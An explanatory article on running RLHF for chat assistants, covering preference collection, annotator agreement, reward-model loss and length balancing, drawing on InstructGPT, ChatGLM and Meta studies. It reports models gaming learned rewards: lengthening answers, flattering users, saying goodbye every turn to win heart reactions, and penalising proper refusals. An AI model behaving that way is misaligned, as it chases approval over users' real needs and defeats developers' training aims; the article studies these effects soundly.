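# How reinforcement learning from human feedback is run on deployed chat assistants

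## What RLHF adds to a chat assistant, and how its stages fit together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT apply RLHF late in training, to a model that can already write fluently and respond to instructions.

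A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over existing text and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The RLHF Book's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

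Pretraining produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. In that lecture, a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida. When asked to write a story about a princess, the GPT-4 base model usually lengthens the request ("about a princess who loves horses") instead of writing the story, according to OpenAI's guide for general readers (2023).

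Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model on those answers, still using next-token prediction. The SFT model answers questions and follows instructions, and RLHF starts from it.

### Why train on comparisons

Developers use RLHF after SFT, rather than just writing more and better examples, partly because good examples are expensive. They become more expensive as models improve and only an expert can write something worth imitating. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for its own assistant, on the grounds that people find it easier to judge an answer than to write the ideal one. Someone who could not plan a cheap trip to Beijing may still see which of two plans is better. In some tasks, people can judge the result but cannot produce an example at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues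 (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots in movements that a person can recognise but cannot demonstrate.

Imitation also has a flaw that more examples would not fix. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that next-token training does not distinguish between important errors, such as invented facts, and trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate the weak examples in the data along with the strong ones. Comparisons provide the missing information because they record that one answer is worse than another.

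Reinforcement learning (training by trial, score and adjustment) needs far more trials than people could practically rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a model, called the reward model, on a limited number of human judgments and used it to score the rest. Much of what makes RLHF difficult is that the policy trains against an approximation of what people want.

### One prompt through the pipeline

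In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the three-stage process that later developers took as standard. They trained an SFT model on about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers, then a reward model on 33,000 prompts with human rankings of answers, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

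One prompt can show how the stages connect. Hou and colleagues give a request for a three-day Beijing itinerary on a budget of under 5,000 as an example of a clear and answerable prompt. Suppose the SFT model answers it twice. The two plans differ because the model samples its tokens at random. Plan A itemises its costs and stays within the budget. Plan B is livelier, but its hotel alone uses up the money. An annotator picks A. The prompt, the two plans and the choice form a preference pair.

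The reward model begins as a copy of the SFT model, with the last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Suppose it scores plan A 0.2 and plan B 0.5 early in training. The difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other, and a deficit of 0.3 gives plan A a 43% chance. The annotator chose A, so the training step shifts the parameters to raise A's score relative to B's. If enough other pairs point the same way, the reward model ends up giving higher scores to plans that respect a budget, including plans that nobody has rated. It may equally end up giving higher scores to itemised lists, because the record of a choice doesn't include the reason for it.

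The same prompt comes up later in the reinforcement learning stage. The language model being trained, now called the policy, writes a new answer, plan C, which is called a rollout. No person reads it. The reward model gives it a score of 1.1, and the developer subtracts a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model it started as. If the penalty here is 0.1, the final reward is 1.0.

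Whether a reward of 1.0 is good depends on the prompt, so another model, the critic, predicts the reward to expect, and its prediction serves as a baseline. If the critic predicted 0.7, plan C has an advantage of 0.3, meaning it scored better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy in small, clipped steps, then makes the tokens of plan C slightly more probable. If the critic had predicted 1.4, PPO would have made them less probable. These single figures are a simplification, since real systems do this calculation token by token. The same parameters produce the answers to every other prompt, so an update made for a travel plan can also alter how the model writes code. Training on a limited set of prompts can therefore improve an assistant generally, but it can also damage abilities it didn't directly target.

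PPO therefore keeps four models in play:

| Model | Usual origin | Changes during PPO? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The SFT model | Yes | Writes the rollouts |
| Critic | A copy of the reward model | Yes | Predicts the expected reward, which serves as the baseline |
| Reward model | The SFT model, after training on preference pairs | No | Scores each finished answer |
| Reference model | A frozen copy of the SFT model | No | Supplies the probabilities from which the KL penalty measures drift |

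Users interact only with the policy. The other three models are used to train it, and they are also large. Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, critic and reward model of the same size, up to 6.7 billion parameters each. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion. This saved computation and avoided the instability they had seen when training a 175-billion-parameter reward model.

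### From Atari games to chat services

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used the method on Atari games and simulated robots before it was applied to text. A contractor watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, typically within 3 to 5 seconds. The reward model learned from these choices while the agent was training against it. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, yet about an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, for which a scoring rule seems hard to write by hand.

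Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts and collected the comparisons in large batches. Their labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. A rate above 50% means that the model outdid the examples it first learned to imitate, although these were the posters' own summaries and so did not set a high standard. The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points, but labelers still preferred the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model to the references roughly 65% of the time.

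Ouyang and colleagues then used the method to fine-tune GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, on a broad mix of requests, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Most of the requests came from customers trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT that was trained only on example answers. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, a prefix with worked examples that steers a base model towards following instructions. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 of the same size without the prefix, and 71% against GPT-3 with it.

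These figures combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, since InstructGPT had been through both stages and GPT-3 through neither. In the same paper, labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time, a comparison that better isolates RLHF. So RLHF added a good deal on top of imitation, at least in the labelers' judgment. But most of these labelers were among the roughly 40 contractors whose choices had trained the reward model, so InstructGPT might merely have been fitted to their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data, and found similar preferences. They still say explicitly that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mainly their labelers and researchers, and they claim nothing about human values at large.

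By October 2023, in its guide, OpenAI was calling RLHF an industry standard.

### The case of ChatGLM

Hou and colleagues at Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and Tsinghua University in Beijing published their account in April 2024. The system they describe trained models of 6 and 32 billion parameters for ChatGLM, a free public assistant available on the web and on phones. They wanted answers that better matched human preferences, above all in Chinese. They also saw a gap in the literature, because most open work on PPO used small models or adjusted only a small share of a model's parameters, and tested the result on tidy academic benchmarks rather than the varied requests a public service receives.

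The paper is a developer's report on its own product, so its claims of improvement warrant the usual caution. Its frank account of what went wrong is more useful. Much of the paper is about three problems.

Reward scores differed widely between prompts and between kinds of task, such as creative writing and mathematics, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. A high score therefore did not reliably indicate a good answer, and training on such scores is unstable.

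The models were also too large for simple hardware arrangements. According to Hou and colleagues, running PPO on a 32-billion-parameter model takes 8 to 16 servers, each with eight high-end GPUs (the processors that train such models), for two to three days. The developer has to divide the models across those GPUs, and the usual way of dividing them for training works poorly for PPO because PPO must also generate text during training.

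The policy also lost abilities. The SFT version of ChatGLM had handled JSON, a structured format that other software reads, correctly, but after RLHF the model sometimes produced invalid JSON. A rater comparing two chat answers may never see this fault, but it breaks any application that depends on the format.

### Repeated rounds and mixed rewards

The Beijing prompt went through the pipeline once, but in production developers repeat the process. They collect comparisons on the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and use it to train the next policy. Besides adding data, this keeps the reward model up to date. As the policy changes, it starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from, which makes the scores less trustworthy. Christiano and colleagues had already found that fresh feedback during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in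 the learned reward.

Early projects followed the stages less strictly than the diagrams suggest. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from SFT models and some from policies already trained by PPO. Stiennon and colleagues revised their procedures as labels accumulated, without cycling strictly through the stages. Repeated rounds of training have since become routine. OpenAI spent six months iterating on post-training before it released GPT-4. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents many rounds as the modern pattern, and in each round a reward model or another language model scores new answers.

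Reward now also comes from sources other than human preference. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the result directly, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For qualities that are harder to check, a developer can ask a capable language model to compare responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that such AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, but that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

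Later GLM models combine several training signals. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes using fixed rules, a reward model trained on human preferences, and feedback from other models. *GLM-5* (2026) also combines rules with learned reward models, and adds answers written by human experts as anchors for style, on the grounds that a model optimised only on model-written text drifts towards verbose, formulaic prose.

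People still do much of the judging. *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a summary in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai of an investigation by the American outlet 404 Media, describes hundreds of hired raters who read users' requests to ChatGPT, score the answers from 1 to 7 and note what works and what does not. Their guidelines warn against mechanical prose and excessive flattery. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human ratings to improve its Claude models, with data from users who have allowed it.

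## Collecting prompts and human preferences

Developers start by choosing prompts, because annotators can only compare answers to the prompts they are given. Hou and colleagues collected prompts to match what people ask for in real applications. They drew up a taxonomy of the intentions behind prompts and made sure that every category had enough examples. A classifier then scored each prompt on whether its intention was clear, its meaning was clear, and a model could answer it. Only prompts that scored well on all three were used in training.

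The Beijing itinerary prompt passed the screening, but three others failed. "The gentleman attended the meeting, dressed in formal attire" makes sense but doesn't indicate what the user wants done with it. "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" has no clear meaning, and "What is the winning lottery number for tomorrow?" requires information no model has. Rule-based filters removed other prompts, such as very short ones.

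An annotator who compares two answers to an incomprehensible prompt has to guess what the user wanted, so the label mostly reflects that guess. But people do send vague and impossible requests to a public assistant, and a good assistant asks what they meant or admits that it can't know. Preference data filtered to remove incomprehensible prompts will teach the model little about responding this way, so it has to learn that elsewhere, most likely during SFT. Ouyang and colleagues also told labelers to skip very unclear prompts, although their guidelines count asking for clarification as helpful.

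Prompts from real use also need some correction. At first, Ouyang and colleagues had too few instructions because people rarely sent them to the original GPT-3, so labelers wrote the first prompts. Once customers were sending requests, the team removed near-duplicates, capped each customer at 200 prompts and stripped personal information from the training set. Even so, almost half of the customer prompts asked the model to generate text of some kind, and about 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

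*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate way of sampling prompts at Meta, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team groups similar prompts and thins out each group, then requires that at least 10% of the sample be opening messages and that no single character supply more than 3%. They aim to keep users engaged, which is not quite the aim of a general assistant, but in both cases a few popular uses can swamp the data.

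### What annotators compare

For each prompt, a ChatGLM annotator sees two answers and picks one. According to the introduction of Hou and colleagues' paper, both answers come from the SFT model, but the section on data collection mentions various chat models and sampling settings (which control how random the wording is). Using a variety of models and settings is better for training the reward model, which will have to score many kinds of answers.

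The annotators judge helpfulness and safety. A helpful answer meets every requirement in the prompt, gives accurate and useful information, and is logically consistent. It must also be fluent, without stray mixing of Chinese and English. For safety, annotators look for harmful or toxic content and anything likely to provoke controversy. They then make a single choice based on overall quality, so they must decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

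For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues wrote rules that normally put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The exception was an answer that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. When labeling the training data, however, the labelers had put helpfulness first, so the reward model learned different priorities from those used to test the assistant. The team chose this because teaching a model when to refuse involved design decisions that they wanted to leave for later.

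For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. The workers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose one to continue with. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

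For a second dataset, the crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the *more* harmful reply, which let them steer the conversation towards as much harm as they could. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this choice also made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

Hou and colleagues ended up with 221,866 comparisons. The dialogues averaged 2.4 turns, with 314.1 tokens of earlier conversation, 104.1 in the prompt and 267.7 in each answer. On average, an annotator had to read about 950 tokens, including both answers, to make each choice.

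### Cycles and ties

Hou and colleagues filter out cyclic preferences, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can satisfy all three preferences. The training loss is lowest when the three scores are equal, so training on these comparisons would pull the scores together without teaching the model which answer is better.

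A cycle may come from carelessness or from annotators using several standards at once. For example, A could beat B on accuracy, B could beat C on tone, and C could beat A because it is shorter. Removing such a cycle hides the fact that the standards differed. Ouyang and colleagues avoided cycles within a single labeling task by having one labeler rank four to nine answers together. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, and it yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

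Ties are a problem because the standard loss needs a winner and a loser. Recording a tie as a win for either answer makes the label arbitrary. Hou and colleagues drop ties. Bai and colleagues did much the same, recording the strength of each preference, discarding the weakest grade, and treating the rest as equally strong. This leaves the reward model with no examples of two different answers being equally good. It will still give such answers slightly different scores, and the policy will train on the difference.

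### How often annotators agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. A separate group, which produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. It therefore isn't clear that screening made labelers more consistent, although the test was also meant to find people who would notice sensitive content.

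Other projects report less agreement. *HREF* (2024), an evaluation set for instruction following, has four human judgments for each pair of answers. The annotators were native English speakers with degrees who had passed a qualifying test on easy pairs. Their average agreement was 67.0%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices, and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. Bai and colleagues, who did not select workers for agreement, measured about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers.

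Disagreement between annotators limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If annotators are interchangeable and each picks the majority's choice with probability *q*, two of them agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², the chance that both side with the majority or both go against it. Agreement of 72.6% corresponds to a *q* of about 0.84. Even a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single annotator's label only about 84% of the time.

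That is the favourable case, in which every pair is equally hard. If people agreed completely on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be 72.6%, the same as the rate of agreement. The real limit is probably somewhere between the two, so a reward model with an accuracy of 60% to 70% is closer to its limit than it would be if the limit were 100%.

Nie and colleagues tested how much this noise matters. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample, and the team trained reward models on different versions of the labels. When tested against one randomly chosen label per pair, a model without this training was right 59.0% of the time and a model trained on such labels 60.2%, so the training seemed to help very little. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same two models scored 66.8% and 71.0%, which showed that the noisy test labels had hidden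 most of the improvement.

A model trained only on unanimous pairs scored 70.9% on the unanimous test, no better than one trained on single labels. This suggests that a developer with money for extra reviews should spend it on the test set. Nie and colleagues caution that their annotators judged how engaging an answer was, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training as well.

### Why comparisons go stale

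The reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy changes, so developers collect human preferences again. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the unreliability appears at high scores, because the first reward model was trained on an early policy's answers, most of which deserved low scores.

Nie and colleagues have unusually direct figures on this. They retrained their reward model as each new batch of comparisons came in and tested every version on every batch. These are the percentages of preferences that each version predicted correctly when annotators judged replies in existing conversations:

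| Reward model's latest training batch | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

A model that was right about 72% of the time on its own batch was right only about 57% of the time on a batch dated less than a month later. When annotators held the conversations themselves, accuracy on later batches was mostly between 50% and 55%, close to chance. Meta was also adding features such as image generation, so these drops can't all be attributed to a better policy. Whatever the cause, the remedy for a developer is to add the new batch to the training data, which restored accuracy without harming performance on the old batches.

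Bai and colleagues collected their data from crowdworkers in three phases. The first phase used a 52-billion-parameter model without RLHF training and yielded 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. In the second, the model wrote several answers, usually 16, and a reward model trained on data from the first phase picked the best ones to show the crowdworkers. This added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harm. In the third, the crowdworkers talked to RLHF models that the team updated roughly every week for about five weeks, which added 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness.

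In each phase, people chose between better answers than in the phase before. Bai and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers probably improved over the same period, so it is harder to credit any gain to the fresh data alone. They also ran controlled experiments with dataset size held fixed to separate the two effects.

Prompts also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent prompts got 10.6% more engagement per active user.

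New comparisons are worth collecting only if they reduce uncertainty about which answers are better. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that repeated collection can fail to do this. In one of their examples, there are three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. An existing method called VPO favours answers whose reward is still uncertain relative to a fixed point of comparison, which here is mainly the good answer. If the good answer hasn't come up yet, VPO keeps sampling the two poor ones because it is still unclear how they compare with it. But people are then asked to compare the poor answers with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the good one.

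Li and Yan show that the method has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. With a maximum reward of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the number is about 11,000. Always comparing against a fixed reference model has the opposite problem. If the reference is poor, the newer answer nearly always wins, and the developer learns little from the annotator's choice.

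One proposal is to compare an answer from the current policy with one from the policy just before it. The guarantee for this method covers a simplified setting with a fixed set of answers and no prompts, so it gives a reason to try the method on chat models but doesn't show that it works on them. Bai and colleagues did something similar for practical reasons, since they often had several RLHF models in the interface at once and could show replies from two of them.

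### Reactions from users

Another weakness of paid comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the labelers did not write the prompts and may misread what the customer wanted. Users know what they wanted, and their reactions cost the developer almost nothing to collect. They can press thumbs up or down, ask for a new answer, or carry on talking.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used feedback from Meta AI users in the form of Love reactions, heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Users left one on about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had a Love reaction. At that rate, it would take roughly 100 million messages to get the positive examples alone.

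They chose Love reactions partly because users who gave them more often were more likely to return. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. The reward model also predicted reactions well. Across ten versions of the assistant that had not been trained for Love reactions, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live reactions.

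Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and randomly assigned users to one of them. The versions gave the Love reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose from about 1,000 per million messages to about 1,100 with a weight of 0.1 (up 9.7%) and about 1,280 with a weight of 0.3 (up 28%).

The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though the experiment assigned users, rather than individual prompts, to groups, and one person's prompts tend to be similar. The 28% gain seems much more reliable.

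Both gains came with drops, of 4% and 16%, in scores from the helpfulness reward model, which Han and colleagues had trained on paid comparisons. The share of responses containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In some conversations the most heavily trained version said goodbye at every turn. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The Love reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals.

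Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users seldom give a thumbs up to a clarifying question but often give one to the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on these ratings tends to give long answers instead of asking questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Some kinds of conversation also get far more thumbs up than others, so the reward model can score well by identifying the kind of conversation, regardless of the answer's quality.

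Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids that last fault, and a developer could collect such comparisons from users by showing them two answers side by side. Nie and colleagues kept comparisons by paid raters as their main source of reward. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only as extra scores when selecting answers for fine-tuning.

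Users also comment on a reply in their next message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained on these comments and each user's longer history, and reported clear improvements over strong baselines when measured user by user. They used a fixed set of conversations, so it remains unclear how well this would work in a continuously updated assistant.

Users' remarks are hard to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first has a language model decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict at all, and rules out silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort rather than the result. *WildReward* (2026) is less strict. It counts "Okay, next question" as neutral, but its grading instructions allow the language model to look at the answer itself and change the label to positive or negative. A label changed this way reflects an AI judge's opinion rather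 than the user's feedback.

### AI judges

A developer can also use a language model instead of users to compare the answers. This is cheap and can be done for any prompt, including rare ones whose answers never get a heart from a user. Such judgments can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue, as described in the first section.

A judge model cannot report what a particular user wanted, a claim *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes in its title. Its method includes having a model revise answers with the user's feedback or with the conversation alone, then checking automatically whether the revision addresses the complaint.

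Judge models also have biases. Hou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to grade ChatGLM, cite earlier work suggesting that GPT-4 favours longer answers, and they acknowledge that length may account for part of their gains in creative writing. They gave GPT-4 a reference answer and grading criteria for each question, which should help with facts but won't necessarily remove a preference for length. Hiring more annotators averages out some of their individual quirks, but asking the same judge model again mostly repeats its bias, and a reward model trained on a million of its judgments will learn that bias well.

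## Training the reward model

The reward model is trained on many thousands of preference pairs to give a score to any single answer. The standard method comes from a model of contests that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In their model, each contestant has a strength, and its chance of beating an opponent is its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths.

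In a reward model, an answer with score r has strength exp(r). Call the prompt x, the chosen answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is then

exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first answer, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

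Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is the product of the probabilities for each pair. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum to minimise, in which each pair contributes a loss of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if it scores 1 point lower.

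Each training step moves the two scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. This probability is 0.27 when the chosen answer leads by 1 point and 0.73 when it trails by 1 point. Pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change the model.

### Scores have no fixed zero

Suppose a reward model gives two Beijing itineraries scores of 2 and 1, and two solutions to a maths problem scores of 9 and 8. Subtracting 13 from both maths scores leaves −4 and −5. The gap is still 1, so the loss is the same. In general, a developer could add any number c(x) to every score for a prompt x, with a different number for each prompt, because

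(r(x, y_w) + c(x)) − (r(x, y_l) + c(x)) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

Annotators never compare an itinerary with a maths solution, so the data doesn't determine c(x). The maths solution that scored 9 may be a worse answer to its prompt than the itinerary that scored 2 is to its own. Hou and colleagues call this "value instability", and it is one source of the variation between prompts that later disturbs PPO.

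Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, show how loosely training determines a score. They trained ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to a single correct answer about who created Superman. They treat this spread as uncertainty about the answer's quality. Some of it probably is, but some may only reflect differences in c(x), which would not affect how the models rank two answers to the same question.

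### Limiting the size of the scores

The loss also doesn't limit the gap. When the model ranks a pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the predicted probability drifts towards 100%, even though people disagree too often to justify such certainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this drift as a common failure of Bradley-Terry training.

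Hou and colleagues saw the distribution of scores swing about during training, and added a second term to the loss, r_w² + r_l², where r_w and r_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. This term is equal to

½(r_w + r_l)² + ½(r_w − r_l)².

The first half of the added term is smallest when the two scores are centred on zero, and the second half grows with the gap between them. The term therefore fixes a level for the scores and limits how far apart they can get.

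The strength of the limit depends on the weight of the term. With a weight λ and a gap Δ = r_w − r_l, the total loss for one pair is −log σ(Δ) + λ(r_w² + r_l²). If the two scores can move freely, the loss is lowest where 2λr_w = σ(−Δ) and 2λr_l = −σ(−Δ). The scores are then equal and opposite, and subtracting one equation from the other gives σ(−Δ) = λΔ. There is no neat formula for Δ, but it is easy to find numerically:

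| Weight λ | Gap Δ at the optimum | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Hou and colleagues don't report the weight they gave this term. If they added it as written, with a weight of 1, their reward model would rarely predict a preference with more than 60% probability. It could still rank answers correctly, but the smaller gaps between rewards would give the KL penalty more influence during PPO, so anyone copying the method has to choose the weight carefully.

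*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar effect in reward models trained on graded judgments (such as "slightly better"). The scores reached extreme values without regularisation but stayed bounded with a regularisation weight of 0.1 or 1.

Some developers penalise only (r_w + r_l)², as in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026). This centres each pair of rewards on zero without limiting the gap between them. It isn't clear that centring improves the ranking. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested this penalty at weights up to 0.1 and left it out of the final recipe.

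Centring doesn't make scores comparable across prompts either. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible answers both end up centred on zero, so a score shows how an answer compares with others to the same prompt, which is the comparison needed to train the policy. But the penalty applies only to training pairs, and Hou and colleagues still found large differences in score between tasks when they ran PPO.

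*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its open chat models, describes asking annotators which answer was better and by how much. Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores before calculating the loss, with a larger margin for clearer preferences. If the margin is 1, a gap of 1 incurs the same loss as a tie would with no margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta found that this made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear winner.

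### Removing the preference for length

People tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers, and a reward model can pick up the length and miss the quality. Hou and colleagues counter this by rebalancing the training data. Suppose they had 100 pairs. They would first calculate the difference in length between the two answers in each pair, in tokens, and sort the pairs into buckets by that difference. Within each bucket, they would then even up the number of pairs won by the longer answer and by the shorter one. With invented numbers, and dropping surplus pairs to achieve the balance, this gives:

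| Length difference | Pairs | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 tokens | 40 | 22 | 18 | 36 |
| 50 to 199 tokens | 40 | 28 | 12 | 24 |
| 200 tokens or more | 20 | 17 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 67 | 33 | 66 |

A reward model that always picked the longer answer would be right 67% of the time before balancing and 50% of the time after. The 67% is higher than the accuracy of ChatGLM's real reward models on their test set.

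The buckets are needed because balancing only the totals would still leave a link between the difference in length and which answer wins. If the developer dropped 34 of the 67 wins for longer answers at random, about 11, 14 and 8 would remain in the three buckets, ordered from the smallest difference to the biggest. The longer answer would then win 8 of the 11 pairs with the biggest difference but only 11 of the 29 with the smallest. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to favor much longer answers and penalize slightly longer ones.

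The same problem can recur inside a bucket. In the last one, the two answers might differ by 900 tokens in each of the three remaining pairs that the longer answer won, but by only 210 in each of the three that the shorter answer won. Hou and colleagues note that narrower buckets remove more of the bias. But narrower buckets also hold fewer pairs, and the developer has to discard any bucket in which the longer answer won every pair. The developer could repeat the scarcer pairs instead of discarding the extra ones, but in this example the model would train on three pairs nearly six times each and might memorise them. Hou and colleagues don't say which method they used or how wide their buckets were.

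Balancing cannot remove a preference for other features that correlate with quality or effort, such as bullet points and headings. It also applies to the dataset as a whole, so longer answers could still win most creative writing pairs and lose most factual ones. And it corrects for every advantage of longer answers as if it were bias, although some answers are longer because they cover everything the user asked for.

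After PPO, the 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM's answers grew from an average of 306 tokens to 380, while the 6-billion-parameter model's shrank from 255 to 237. The paper's ablation experiments don't include a run without length balancing, so it is hard to know how much the balancing helped.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other corrections, including dividing the score by the length of the answer, or using regression to estimate the effect of length and subtracting it. Dividing by length works badly with scores centred on zero, because about half of them are negative. A score of −1 becomes −0.01 for an answer of 100 tokens and −0.002 for one of 500, so lengthening a bad answer would raise its score. *BaseReward* reports no improvement from dividing by the logarithm of the length.

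A larger reward model may help more. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise the reward by making answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

### How accurate the reward models are

Hou and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs with carefully checked human labels, and counted how often the preferred answer got the higher score. They set the results beside the figures for Llama 2:

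| Reward model | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM, 6 billion parameters | 64% | 59% |
| ChatGLM, 32 billion | 68% | 65% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | not given | about 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | not given | about 61% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | not given | about 64% |

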